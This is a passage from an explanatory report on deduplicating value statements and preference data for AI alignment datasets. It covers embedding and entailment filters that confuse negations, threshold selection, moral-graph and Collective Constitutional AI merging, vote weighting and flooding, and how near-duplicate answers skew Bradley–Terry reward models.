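Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.75, B and C also have 0.75, and A and C have 0.55. With a threshold of 0.70 and the order A, B, C, the program keeps A, deletes B and keeps C. If B comes first, with the same data and threshold, the program deletes both A and C, leaving only B and nothing about betrayal.

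Clustering avoids this dependence on order but can delete a document without keeping a similar one. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* links every pair of documents whose similarity is above the threshold, puts all connected documents into one cluster, and keeps one document per cluster. In the example, B links A to C, so all three form a cluster even though the similarity between A and C is below the threshold. If the program keeps A, it deletes B and C, and nothing similar to C remains. Greedy removal avoids this problem because it deletes an item only if it has kept a similar one.

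A long chain of near-duplicates can connect texts with almost nothing in common. If each link has a cosine similarity of at least c, the two ends of a two-link chain can have a similarity as low as 2c² − 1, which is 0.28 when c is 0.8 and about zero when c is 0.7. The minimum is higher with Jaccard similarity, where two links of 0.8 guarantee at least 0.6 between the ends, but a long enough chain can still join texts that share no shingles.

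The program also needs a rule for choosing which near-duplicate to keep. Keeping the first is simple, but the order of items in a file may be arbitrary. If the items are sorted by quality beforehand, the first is also the highest-rated. *FineWeb2* keeps one document from each cluster and records the cluster's original size, so a developer can later account for how common the text was.

Wang and colleagues chose a varied set directly instead of deleting similar pairs. They had GPT-6.1-Sol write criteria for judging answers, based on 70 preference pairs, and 68 sets of criteria passed a check by another model. After removing exact duplicates, they measured the variety of a selection S with

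C(S) = ½ log det(I + E·Eᵀ / (ε²n)).

Here n is the number of items selected, E is a matrix whose columns are their embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 0.5. The determinant grows as the embeddings spread out in more directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single item scores 0.80, and adding an exact copy leaves the score unchanged. Adding an item with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the first instead raises the score to 0.93, and one with a similarity of 0 raises it to 1.10.

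Wang and colleagues worked through the items in batches of ten, repeatedly adding whichever item raised the score most, and stopped when the gain fell below 0.002. This left 29 of the 68 items, which GPT-6.1-Sol then turned into 25 general criteria. Within a batch, an item's position in the file no longer determines whether it is kept. However, the result still depends on which items share a batch, and the 0.002 cutoff is itself a threshold.

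### A filter for lists of values

Sorensen and colleagues built a greedy filter into the system around Kaleido and tested it with human raters. For each situation, Kaleido generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties. The system scores them for relevance, discards those below a cut-off, and works through the rest from most to least relevant. It accepts a candidate only if its word overlap and cosine similarity with everything accepted so far are both below set limits, so it keeps the more relevant of two near-duplicates.

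The system compares values only with other values, rights with rights, and duties with duties, so it can't catch a value that reappears as a right. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", the final list contains both "Safety" and "Right to safety". It also contains "Rule-following" and "Law-abiding behavior", two values that are arguably the same. Sorensen and colleagues tuned the limits to make the system's lists match GPT-4's wording as closely as possible, rather than basing them on people's judgements of which values are the same.

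To test the similarity filter, for each of 200 situations two raters compared the system's list with one by GPT-4. With the filter, the system's win rate rose from 50.0% to 55.5% overall, from 60.5% to 65.1% for coverage, and from 52.9% to 58.9% for accuracy. Both versions averaged 8.2 items per list, which makes the comparison fairer because raters tended to prefer longer lists. A version averaging 11.1 items won 58.0% of the overall comparisons, and one averaging 5.0 items won only 39.0%.

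The filter probably helped, but the evidence is modest. If the 400 judgements of each version were independent, the difference between two win rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 5.5-point gap could be partly or wholly due to chance. Raters agreed on the overall verdict only 57% of the time. They also judged the lists as readers, and nobody compared a model trained on filtered lists with one trained on unfiltered lists.

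## How can a pipeline tell a restated value from a different one?

A similarity filter works only if restatements score higher than statements with a different meaning, and with values the opposite often happens. "It is wrong to lie to a friend" and "It is not wrong to lie to a friend" share seven of their eight distinct words, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.875. "Deceiving people close to you is immoral" means nearly the same as the first sentence, but the two share only 2 of 12 distinct words, for a score of 0.17. A threshold low enough to merge these two would also merge the first sentence with its negation.

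A writer can reverse a statement by adding or swapping one word, but has to replace most of the words to restate it. In a small set of software and clinical instructions, Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found that reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, while full restatements had about 0.06.

### How embedding models handle opposites

Embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as meaning. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and used a program to negate the first sentence in each. For pairs rated roughly equivalent, embedding models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to its partner about 52% of the time. Even for the pairs rated most similar, this happened about 23% of the time. Cao points out that the rating scale mainly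 reflects topic, so a model can do well on it without distinguishing a claim from its denial.

Opposing statements about values usually differ by more than the word "not". *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) used arguments from Kialo, a debating website, to compare the similarity scores of arguments on the same side with those of arguments on opposite sides. With a popular embedding model, the two sets of scores had almost the same distribution, with a divergence of 0.004, where 0 means identical. Kaleido's similarity filter uses the same model.

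Further training made the model better at separating opposing views. A light version raised the divergence to 0.44 but lowered the model's correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining the whole model raised the divergence to 0.71 but lowered the correlation to 0.63. Such training can therefore make a model worse at recognising that two texts are about the same thing.

Newer and larger models have the same weakness. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) prompted Qwen3-Embedding-8B to retrieve arguments for or against a given claim. Of the arguments it retrieved, 39.7% were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Fine-tuning reduced this to 2%. On another dataset, however, the share of arguments that took the right side of a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A more varied training mix, including arguments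 that another model had edited to switch sides, partly restored the model's accuracy on topic. Two smaller models became worse at telling the sides apart when trained on more varied mixes.

Frias tested a deduplication filter that removes a document as redundant when its cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.95. In the tests, the filter dropped a document that disagreed with the other one between 20% and 90% of the time. Frias also tested a program meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged none of 56 altered instructions, including one in which "withhold the study drug" had become "administer the study drug". That pair had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

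Some embeddings contain the information needed to tell a paraphrase from a reversal. When Frias compared paraphrases and reversals that shared equally many words with the original, the best two models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. But the best cut-offs for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording typically differed by about 0.26, so no single cut-off worked well for both. These figures are rough because the tests used only ten pairs per condition and one person's labels.

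Cao's remedy tries to use this information without retraining the model. It takes a set of sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation, and measures how much each number in the embedding helps place the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the negation is. It then gives the most helpful numbers more weight. This improved results on negation tasks. A pipeline can keep the original embeddings for finding texts on the same topic.

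### Comparing valence separately

If the data record valence in a separate field, a pipeline can use that field instead of an embedding to detect opposition. In ValuePrism, for example, a pipeline can use embeddings to match situations and value names, then merge two entries only if their valences also match.

This works only if the labels are right. Crowdworkers who checked a sample for Sorensen and colleagues judged about 93% of GPT-4's valence labels correct. If errors are independent, at least one label will be wrong in about 13% of pairs. Kaleido returns a probability for each valence, so a developer could have a person check the uncertain cases.

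Free-standing statements are harder to label. "It is wrong to lie to a friend" opposes lying, but "It is not wrong to lie to a friend" only permits it, and someone who accepts the second statement may still think honesty is better. ValuePrism's third label, "either", doesn't mean permission, so a pipeline for moral rules may need separate labels for what a statement requires, permits and forbids.

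### Testing entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if accepting the first requires accepting the second. If each entails the other, they are equivalent. "Tell your friend the truth" entails "Do not lie to your friend", but the reverse doesn't hold, because a person can avoid lying by staying silent. A pipeline that checks entailment in both directions would therefore keep both statements. If it checked only one direction, it could treat them as repeats and keep only the second, which would lose the duty to speak up.

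Entailment classifiers read two texts together and usually label the relation as entailment, contradiction or neither, so in principle they can catch both reversals and differences in scope. Reading the texts together seems to help with negation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compared 20 models and found that nearly all those that embed each text separately did poorly. All those that read both texts together did well except one, which was an entailment classifier.

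Frias found that an entailment classifier could be unreliable on new material. It ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones about 83% of the time on one set of instructions, but only 53% of the time on a set written in a separate session. That is barely better than chance, though the sample was small and the range is 36% to 71%. Sparacino and colleagues tried a second model that read each claim and argument together, but it only reduced the share of arguments on the wrong side from 39.7% to 38.5%.

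These models are also slow. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate 32 milliseconds per pair for a small classifier on an older graphics chip. At that speed, one chip would need about 24 years to compare all 24 billion pairs in ValuePrism. Comparing each entry with only the ten entries whose embeddings are nearest would take about 19 hours, or twice that to test each pair in both directions.

Entailment scores can also produce a shortlist for people to judge. To see whether ValuePrism covered the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Sorensen and colleagues extracted 41 rights from it and used entailment scores to find the 20 closest ValuePrism entries for each. They then read the candidates and found a match for 97.5% of the rights.

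### Asking a language model, or the author

A developer can also give a language model written criteria and ask it whether two statements express the same value. The criteria matter because researchers disagree about what counts as the same. One test described in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats a hedged version of a statement as fully similar to the original, while Frias counts a change from "must" to "should" as a change in meaning. For value data, someone has to decide whether "You must never lie to a friend" and "You should try not to lie to a friend" are one value or two, and a developer who relies on a similarity threshold makes that decision without stating it.

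Written criteria show how the decision is made, but the model may not apply them well. Frias proposes, as an idea to test, using a model to judge pairs only for the kinds of change it has been shown to catch. A developer could start by testing the model on pairs that differ only in a negation, a quantity, the strength of a duty or the people it covers.

Whether two statements express the same value sometimes depends on what the writer meant. Only the person who wrote "Do not deceive someone who trusts you" may know whether it is about honesty or loyalty. Asking is practical while people are still taking part in a study, but much harder once the data are published. If a language model wrote the statement, a developer can only ask people who endorse it what they take it to mean.

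### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

Any method that returns a score needs a cut-off. To choose one, people label a sample of pairs as "same" or "different", and the developer measures precision and recall at several cut-offs. Precision is the share of merged pairs that were labeled "same". Recall is the share of pairs labeled "same" that the program merges.

Suppose that people label 200 pairs and judge 60 of them to be the same. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

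| Threshold | Pairs merged | Really the same | Precision | Recall | Precision if opposites are removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 110 | 57 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 64 | 48 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.90 | 26 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers precision here because four of the ten highest-scoring pairs differ only by a word such as "not". If a valence check removes these opposites first, precision rises steadily with the threshold.

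The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A wrong merge can delete a value from the dataset, while a missed duplicate leaves an extra copy that a later step may still catch. A developer who wants to preserve rare values might therefore choose 0.90 with a valence check, even though this misses two-thirds of the duplicates.

The sample also has to resemble the data. Randomly drawn pairs would include almost no duplicates, so it makes sense to label pairs with high scores, but this makes precision look better than it is. If the full set of candidates had ten times as many non-duplicates per duplicate as the sample, precision at a threshold of 0.80 without the valence check would fall from 0.75 to about 0.23, while recall would stay the same. Developers can correct for this by sampling a known fraction of pairs from each score range and weighting the results accordingly. Sample size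 also matters, because with only 60 true duplicates, a measured recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.10.

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on the next. To repair the program that flags altered instructions, Frias tried a rule that combined cosine similarity and word overlap. Frias tuned the rule on one set of examples and tested it on two others. Its accuracy, averaged over faithful and altered instructions, was 75% on one but only 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session. It would be sensible to test a threshold on statements from a different source, and again whenever the generator or the topics change.

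### The moral graph deduplicator

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, identified restated values by combining an embedding search with a language model's judgement and the participant's own opinion. They were building a moral graph, whose links record which values participants judged wiser than others in a particular context. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, about an abortion the user is considering, a child who won't do his homework, or the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what a good answer should consider.

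Each interview produced a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when making a choice. The list leaves out purely practical considerations. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may consider whether it's open and whether it allows for intimacy, but only the second would belong on the card.

This format can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all come from people who say they value honesty. "Epistemic Humility" is about the strength of the speaker's evidence, "Honest Exchange" is about how the listener might misread the speaker's words, and "Embodied Authenticity" is about whether the words feel true to the speaker. A program that compared only the word "honesty" would merge all three.

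To find shared values, the deduplicator keeps a pool of canonical values, each of which stands for a group of cards judged to express the same value. The pool starts empty, and the program processes each new card as follows:

1. It creates the participant's card but doesn't show it to them yet.
2. It searches the pool for canonical cards with similar embeddings. The embeddings cover only the list of things to pay attention to, so a similar title can't produce a match.
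3. It asks a language model whether any of these cards could be the same value.
4. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card and rates how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise, the new card joins the pool.

The language model may merge two cards only if all four of these criteria hold:

- A person told to follow one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as a person told to follow the other.
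- Someone who had expressed one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards are about equally detailed.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to match.

These criteria are much stricter than a similarity threshold. Requiring equal detail keeps a general value from absorbing a specific one, and the first criterion should rule out reversals. But the last two criteria that mention people require the model to predict how those people would react to a card they haven't seen. The order of arrival also matters, because the first person to express a value supplies the wording that later participants see.

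The study ended with 85 deduplicated values, about one for every six participants. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants afterwards, 95% felt that their deduplicated value represented them well. This is encouraging, and few other deduplication methods involve asking participants at all.

### What the 95% figure leaves open

Participants whose cards matched saw the canonical card before their own, so they were judging whether it described them well, not whether it was the same as what they had expressed. People with different values might all approve of a card if it is broad or appealing enough. The figure also doesn't measure missed duplicates. Two of the 85 values could be restatements of each other, and the participants who expressed them could still feel well represented.

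Some people may also accept a plausible card just to finish the interview. In one published transcript, a Christian participant received a card saying that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. They agreed, but only for Christian users, because encouraging other faiths would violate their own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, although the graph is meant to shape a model that many people use. When it asked again, the participant said no. The third time, they answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value. The transcript doesn't show a revised card with that condition. The participant was judging their own card, but people could have similar reservations when they approve a merged one.

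Participants often agreed elsewhere in the study too. After seeing their value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, 89% of participants said its position was fair. The process may have been fair, or people may have been inclined to agree with what they were shown.

Language models could have made the values look more alike before deduplication began. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, and a prompted model was used to write the cards and match them. If the model tends to put unusual concerns into familiar language, two people with different values could receive similar cards, and both might find them acceptable. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in the stories GPT-4 wrote to help participants compare values, and say more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway people.

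The remaining 5% also matter. They would be 25 people out of 500, and an average can't show whether they were spread evenly or were mostly people with rare values. Klingefjord and colleagues believe they could raise the figure to 99%, for example by using participants' approval to adjust the embeddings. But that would train the system to find cards people approve of, which may not be the ones that match.

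A better test would show participants their own card beside the canonical one and ask what, if anything, was lost. It could also show some of them a similar card that the model rejected as a match. If people approved of the rejected cards nearly as often, the 95% would be weak evidence that the merged values were the same.

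## Should repeated statements be counted, merged or deleted?

When a pipeline finds that two statements express the same value, the developer has to decide whether to count, merge or delete the repeat. If a hundred people independently write that chatbots should be honest, that is evidence that many people want honest chatbots. A hundred copies from one model mostly reflect the prompt and the phrases the model is likely to produce. Because the text can be identical in both cases, the right choice depends on who or what wrote it and on what the developer wants the count to measure.

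### What a count is evidence of

A developer might take a high count to mean that many people hold a value, or that the value is a good one. The first conclusion only requires that the statements come from different people. If a hundred people got their view from the same sermon, a developer who wants to represent public opinion should still count them all. But the shared source matters when judging whether the value is good, because repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger.

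*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) studies the second kind of inference for factual questions. (A Sybil attack is one participant posing as many.) Suppose three analysts predict that a firm will default. One may have looked at its accounts, another at its bank payments and the third at its suppliers, or all three may have read the same credit report. Bara proves that no program can reliably tell these situations apart from the reports alone.

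In an experiment by Bara, language model agents reported on constructed documents, and a program combined their reports as if they were independent. The program's range of estimates contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because the range had become far too narrow. Removing similar reports is a poor remedy. The number of groups that a deduplication program found changed by about 1.4 when Bara changed how alike the reports looked, but by only 0.04 when Bara quadrupled the number of real sources.

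If a developer does know which statements share a source, there is a standard discount. Let m be the number of statements and ρ the correlation between their errors. Together they are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent statements. A hundred statements with a correlation of 0.05 are worth about 17, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two. Bara shows that the formula is exact in a simple statistical model where every pair of reports is equally correlated. Values have no answer key from which to estimate ρ, so for value data the formula is only a guide. It does suggest that a generator's thousandth statement about honesty should count for almost nothing.

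### Three ways to weight a value

Imagine a dataset with statements from 100 people, of whom 60 name honesty, 30 kindness and 10 saving face. A developer adds 900 statements from a model, 850 about honesty and 50 about kindness. Each weighting rule gives a different dataset:

| Rule | Honesty | Kindness | Saving face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every record | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Merge, and weight by number of people | 60% | 30% | 10% |
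| Merge, and weight every value equally | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Keeping every record works well when each record comes from a different person and everyone had the same chance to contribute. The developer doesn't have to judge which statements are the same, so no rare value disappears in a mistaken merge. But in mixed data like this, the model's repeated patterns outweigh the people's answers.

Merging with a count means storing one statement for each value, along with the number of people who expressed it. This keeps what people said separate from how much weight it gets, so the developer can change the weights later without collecting the data again. Weighting by the square root of the count, for instance, would give 47%, 33% and 19%. The main drawback is that this method requires a record of who wrote each statement.

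Giving each value equal weight makes sense if the data are meant to teach a model which considerations exist. A model that advises people all over the world should know about saving face even if few people in the sample mentioned it. But a value that one person named as a joke then gets as much weight as one that 60 people share. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides values. If honesty is split into three values and the other two aren't split, its share rises from 33% to 60%.

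Even in web text, documents with more duplicates aren't always better. *FineWeb2* merged each cluster of duplicates into one document, then used the cluster's original size to decide how often to repeat that document. In most of the languages checked, the quality filters had removed an above-average share of both the documents that appeared only once and those that appeared most often. *FineWeb2* therefore included documents from the cluster sizes with the lowest removal rates ten times, and those from sizes with above-average removal rates once. This generally improved the trained models. The weights were based on quality rather than public support, but the method shows how duplicates can be merged first and weighted afterwards.

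### Coordinated flooding

Each rule is vulnerable to flooding in a different way. The table uses the same 100 people, without the model's statements, and gives the share of the total weight that new values would receive if somebody tried to push them into the data.

| Attack | Every record | Number of people | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person submits 1,000 copies | 91% | 1% | 25% |
| Twenty people submit 50 copies each | 91% | 17% | 25% |
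| One person opens 500 fake accounts and submits one copy from each | 83% | 83% | 25% |
| One person submits seven different new values | 7% | 7% | 70% |

Counting people handles the first attack well but fails if the developer can't tell real people from fake accounts. Equal weight limits the effect of copies, but it rewards anybody who can produce many new values, and a language model can generate them in seconds. Clone-resistant weights, such as those in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026), also address copying but don't establish who is behind a statement.

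*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a study of how to select arguments for online deliberation, leaves identity verification to the surrounding system, and its simulations assume that nobody votes twice. One simulated attack still targets counts of distinct authors. Members of a coalition publish a single item and then all endorse it, so that it has many real supporters instead of one. It's debatable whether a developer should resist this, because twenty real people who agree to back the same statement may be manipulating the process, or they may be an ordinary campaign group.

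### When people disagree about the same pair

With preference pairs, the repeats may conflict. Suppose ten people compare answers a and b, and seven prefer a. The developer has several options:

| What the developer keeps | Best-fitting chance of preferring a | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| All ten records | 0.7 | 10 |
| One record chosen at random | 1 (70% of the time) or 0 (30% of the time) | 1 |
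| The majority label | 1 | 1 |
| One record with a label of 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Nothing, because the labels conflict | none | 0 |

Keeping one record at random removes the disagreement from the data, and three times in ten it keeps only the minority's label. Across thousands of similar pairs, these errors would roughly average out, though the labels would be noisier than necessary. The errors from using the majority label don't average out, because this method drops the minority's label every time. Deleting pairs with conflicting labels, as Wang and colleagues did, leaves only questions on which people agree.

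Merging to a label of 0.7 keeps the split. If d is the score of a minus the score of b, the loss for the pair becomes

−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d),

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, or d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. This is the same best fit as with all ten records, but the pair no longer counts ten times as much as a pair that one person judged.

The merged record should also say how many people voted. Seven votes out of ten is weak evidence of a majority, since ten people drawn at random from an evenly divided population would split 7 to 3 or wider about a third of the time. A split of 700 to 300 gives the same label but leaves almost no doubt that most of the population agrees with it.

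Who or what voted also matters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes into such labels on four datasets, counting a tie as half a vote for each answer. Six votes for a, two for b and two ties therefore also give 0.7. In one of the datasets, the ten "voters" are reward models. Their split may be useful for measuring uncertainty, but it isn't a split among ten people.

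Disagreement of this kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found diverging labels on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, both human-labelled datasets. Few of the causes they identified were mistakes. People wanted different amounts of detail, read vague requests differently, or disagreed about whether the model should have refused. The original HelpSteer2 release left out the examples with high disagreement.

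Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models both on majority labels and on every annotator's label. In MultiPref, where every pair has four annotators, training on every label is close to training on merged labels. It made the reward model less confident, even on pairs where annotators agreed. The average predicted chance of preferring the answer the model scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on those pairs, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. But the model still couldn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. Models that predicted a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, did better. So a label of 0.7 preserves the disagreement in the data, but an ordinary reward model trained on it may not learn to identify disagreement in new cases.

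Reinforcement learning can also undo the split, because it widens the gap between a and b. If a and b start out equally likely and the training strength k is 3, the model gives the minority's answer only 7% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training several reward models so that the share of models preferring a matches the share of people who do. Each reward model can then guide its own version of the language model.

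They also point out that many different populations could produce the same percentages. With only merged labels, a developer can't tell whether the same three people dissent every time, perhaps because they share a religion, or whether different people dissent on each question. Keeping an anonymous code for each annotator would preserve this information.

### How Collective Constitutional AI handled repeats

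Huang and colleagues had to decide how to handle repeated statements when they wrote a constitution from the views of 1,002 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's statements. They started from 21 example statements the researchers had written, and had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

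Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, and reworded some others to save them. This left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

The team then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, and a statement's score was the estimated probability that a member of the first group would agree with it, multiplied by the same probability for the second group. To decide how many statements to keep, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The cut-off score was 0.723.

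Finally, three people independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. They merged three statements about accessibility for people with disabilities into one, and ten about objectivity and bias into four. This left 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution.

Huang and colleagues merged statements partly to stop repeated ideas from gaining extra weight, and partly because they didn't know how training would work with a long and repetitive constitution. The concern about weight was reasonable because the number of repeats depended partly on what the platform had shown people. A participant who was shown a statement about honesty could vote for it, while one who wasn't might write another. Although real people wrote the repeats, votes were a better measure of support in this case.

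The final constitution gave every principle equal weight, so votes didn't affect how much each one counted. Huang and colleagues mention that one could instead keep all the statements and weight them by votes or consensus scores during training. In their first account of the project, they wrote that keeping duplicates would "in some sense" have better preserved majority opinions, and that they weren't sure they had made the right trade-off. They didn't train a model on an unmerged list, so the effect of merging on the model is unknown.

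The merging also left a lot of repetition. At least eight of the 75 principles are about truthfulness or accuracy, including "as truthful as possible", "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible" and "most grounded in facts". Only one is mainly about privacy. If training draws principles at random, truthfulness comes up at least eight times as often as privacy, a ratio that nobody chose, though it may well be what the public wanted.

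Some merges changed the meaning. The team merged "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial". Someone who thinks fairness requires extra help for disadvantaged people could support the first statement and reject the second.

### What happened to minority views

The consensus score is stricter than majority rule because both groups have to approve, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If both groups approve equally, each needs about 85% approval for the statement to pass the cut-off. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57 and fails.

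Requiring agreement between groups protects each group from principles it strongly opposes, but it doesn't get a group's distinctive values into the constitution. The public statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The groups didn't agree on either, so both were left out, and the constitution doesn't record that people were divided.

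Klingefjord and colleagues reject vote counts for a different reason. They think popular values tend to be middling, and people with relevant experience may know better. They rank values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages. A value gains more from being judged wiser than a well-supported value than from being judged wiser than an obscure one. In their abortion scenario, a value from a woman who had considered an abortion rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This is only one value in one scenario, and the method depends on participants being able to recognise wisdom.

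### Were the surfaced statements too vague?

A count means little if people read the statement differently. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize Collective Constitutional AI on these grounds. They list statements such as "The AI should be fun" and ask whether everyone who votes for one holds the same value. They also quote the fourth principle in the public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Its principles about choosing the "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable" response are hardly clearer.

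Some of their evidence is weaker. Their list of supposedly shared values includes "The AI should not give advice", which Huang and colleagues had excluded for low agreement. It also includes a statement about rectifying historical injustices, which isn't among the 75 principles and was one of the researchers' own examples. A sample conversation meant to show that the public's principles are vague uses two principles from Anthropic's constitution instead.

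Huang and colleagues don't seem to have replied directly, but they concede in their paper that people may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to apply it. They suggest asking participants for more structured statements or for judgements about particular cases. Merging probably made the problem worse in places, since a sentence broad enough to cover several statements tends to be less specific than any of them.

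### Who loses entries when duplicates go

Deduplication can also affect groups of people unequally. The clearest evidence comes from images. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models to match pictures with captions, using either a large web dataset or a version of it from which SemDeDup had removed half the images. Performance on standard tests barely changed.

They then measured how often each model correctly identified what people in photographs were doing or what job they had, and compared the results for different groups. A gap of 0 would mean the model did equally well for the groups being compared.

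| Gap in recognition | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, worst category | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone, worst category | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

SemDeDup widened the gender gaps, slightly narrowed the age gaps and had mixed effects for skin tone. In a smaller test on labelled photographs, it reduced the share of people outside the largest gender group from 32.9% to 31.9%.

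With FairDeDup, the developer lists groups to protect. From each set of near-duplicate images, the program keeps the one that best matches whichever group is least represented so far. This improved on SemDeDup in most comparisons, though the average gap between middle-aged and younger people grew. The method relies on an embedding model to recognise the groups, so it can inherit that model's biases.

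Results for text are less clear. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) compared language models trained on ordinary and deduplicated versions of the same general text. Deduplication increased gender bias at some model sizes and reduced it at others, with no consistent trend. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) found that deduplication removed a larger share of the Bulgarian and Slovak text than of the English text, perhaps only because the Bulgarian and Slovak text contained more repeats.

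No published study seems to have run this test on preference pairs or value statements. The harm is plausible because an embedding model trained mostly on English text might separate several forms of honesty but place respect for elders and duty to parents so close together that a filter merges them. If contributors have given their backgrounds, a developer could check for this by comparing how many distinct values each group has before and after deduplication.

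## How do near-duplicate answers change a learned reward?

Near-duplicate answers can distort a reward model even when no annotator's vote appears twice. Suppose a developer has removed every copied record, but three of the five answers to a prompt give the same advice in different words. Each comparison with one of those three is a separate, honest judgement, but the other two answers are compared mostly with that same advice, and an answer's score depends on which answers it is compared with.

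### Why scores follow average win rates

Take a single prompt, and suppose the developer knows the share p(a, b) of annotators who prefer a to b for every pair of answers. Suppose too that the reward model can give each answer any score without affecting the others. If d = r(a) − r(b), the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

−p(a, b) log σ(d) − (1 − p(a, b)) log σ(−d).

As r(a) rises, this loss changes at the rate σ(d) − p(a, b), which is the predicted share minus the real one. With only two answers, the best fit makes these equal. With more answers, each score has to serve in several comparisons at once, and a divided population may not fit any set of scores exactly. The best the fit can do is make the errors for each answer cancel out. So for every answer a,

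Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b), summing over all answers b.

This is the first-order condition for minimizing the loss. Dividing it by the number of answers shows that each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average real win rate.

To derive the ranking, we first add to both sums a tie between a and itself, worth one half, which keeps the condition true. Then let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(b)) over all answers b, which is the predicted win rate of an answer with score t. The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t. Since f(r(a)) equals a's average win rate, an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

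Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Researchers rediscovered it several times before anyone applied it to language models. The average win rate is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

Answers that appear in comparisons more often count for more in the average. The theorem in its general form therefore concerns an answer's chance of beating another answer drawn at random from whatever process supplies them. That process is usually a language model, so which answers the model tends to produce affects which answer people appear to like best.

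### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have known about this problem since at least 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed a test for voting rules called independence of clones. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them. A rule passes the test if removing one clone never changes whether a given outsider wins and, whenever a clone would have won, one of the remaining clones still wins (definition as summarised in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025).

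Under the Borda count, adding a near-duplicate candidate can change the winner. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by three points to two. B's party then nominates a second candidate, B′, whom every voter ranks just below B. The three voters now give A two points each and B one, while the other two give B two points each and A none. B wins by seven points to six. If each voter had named only a favourite, B′ would have received no votes and A would still have won.

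### How two copies reverse a ranking

With preference data, the winner can be an answer that nobody copied, unlike in the Borda election, where the copied candidate benefits. Suppose ten people judge three answers about the friend's bad novel. Answer A tells her the truth gently, B praises the book, and C suggests that she ask an editor. Five people rank them A, B, C. Two rank them B, C, A, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A and C tie.

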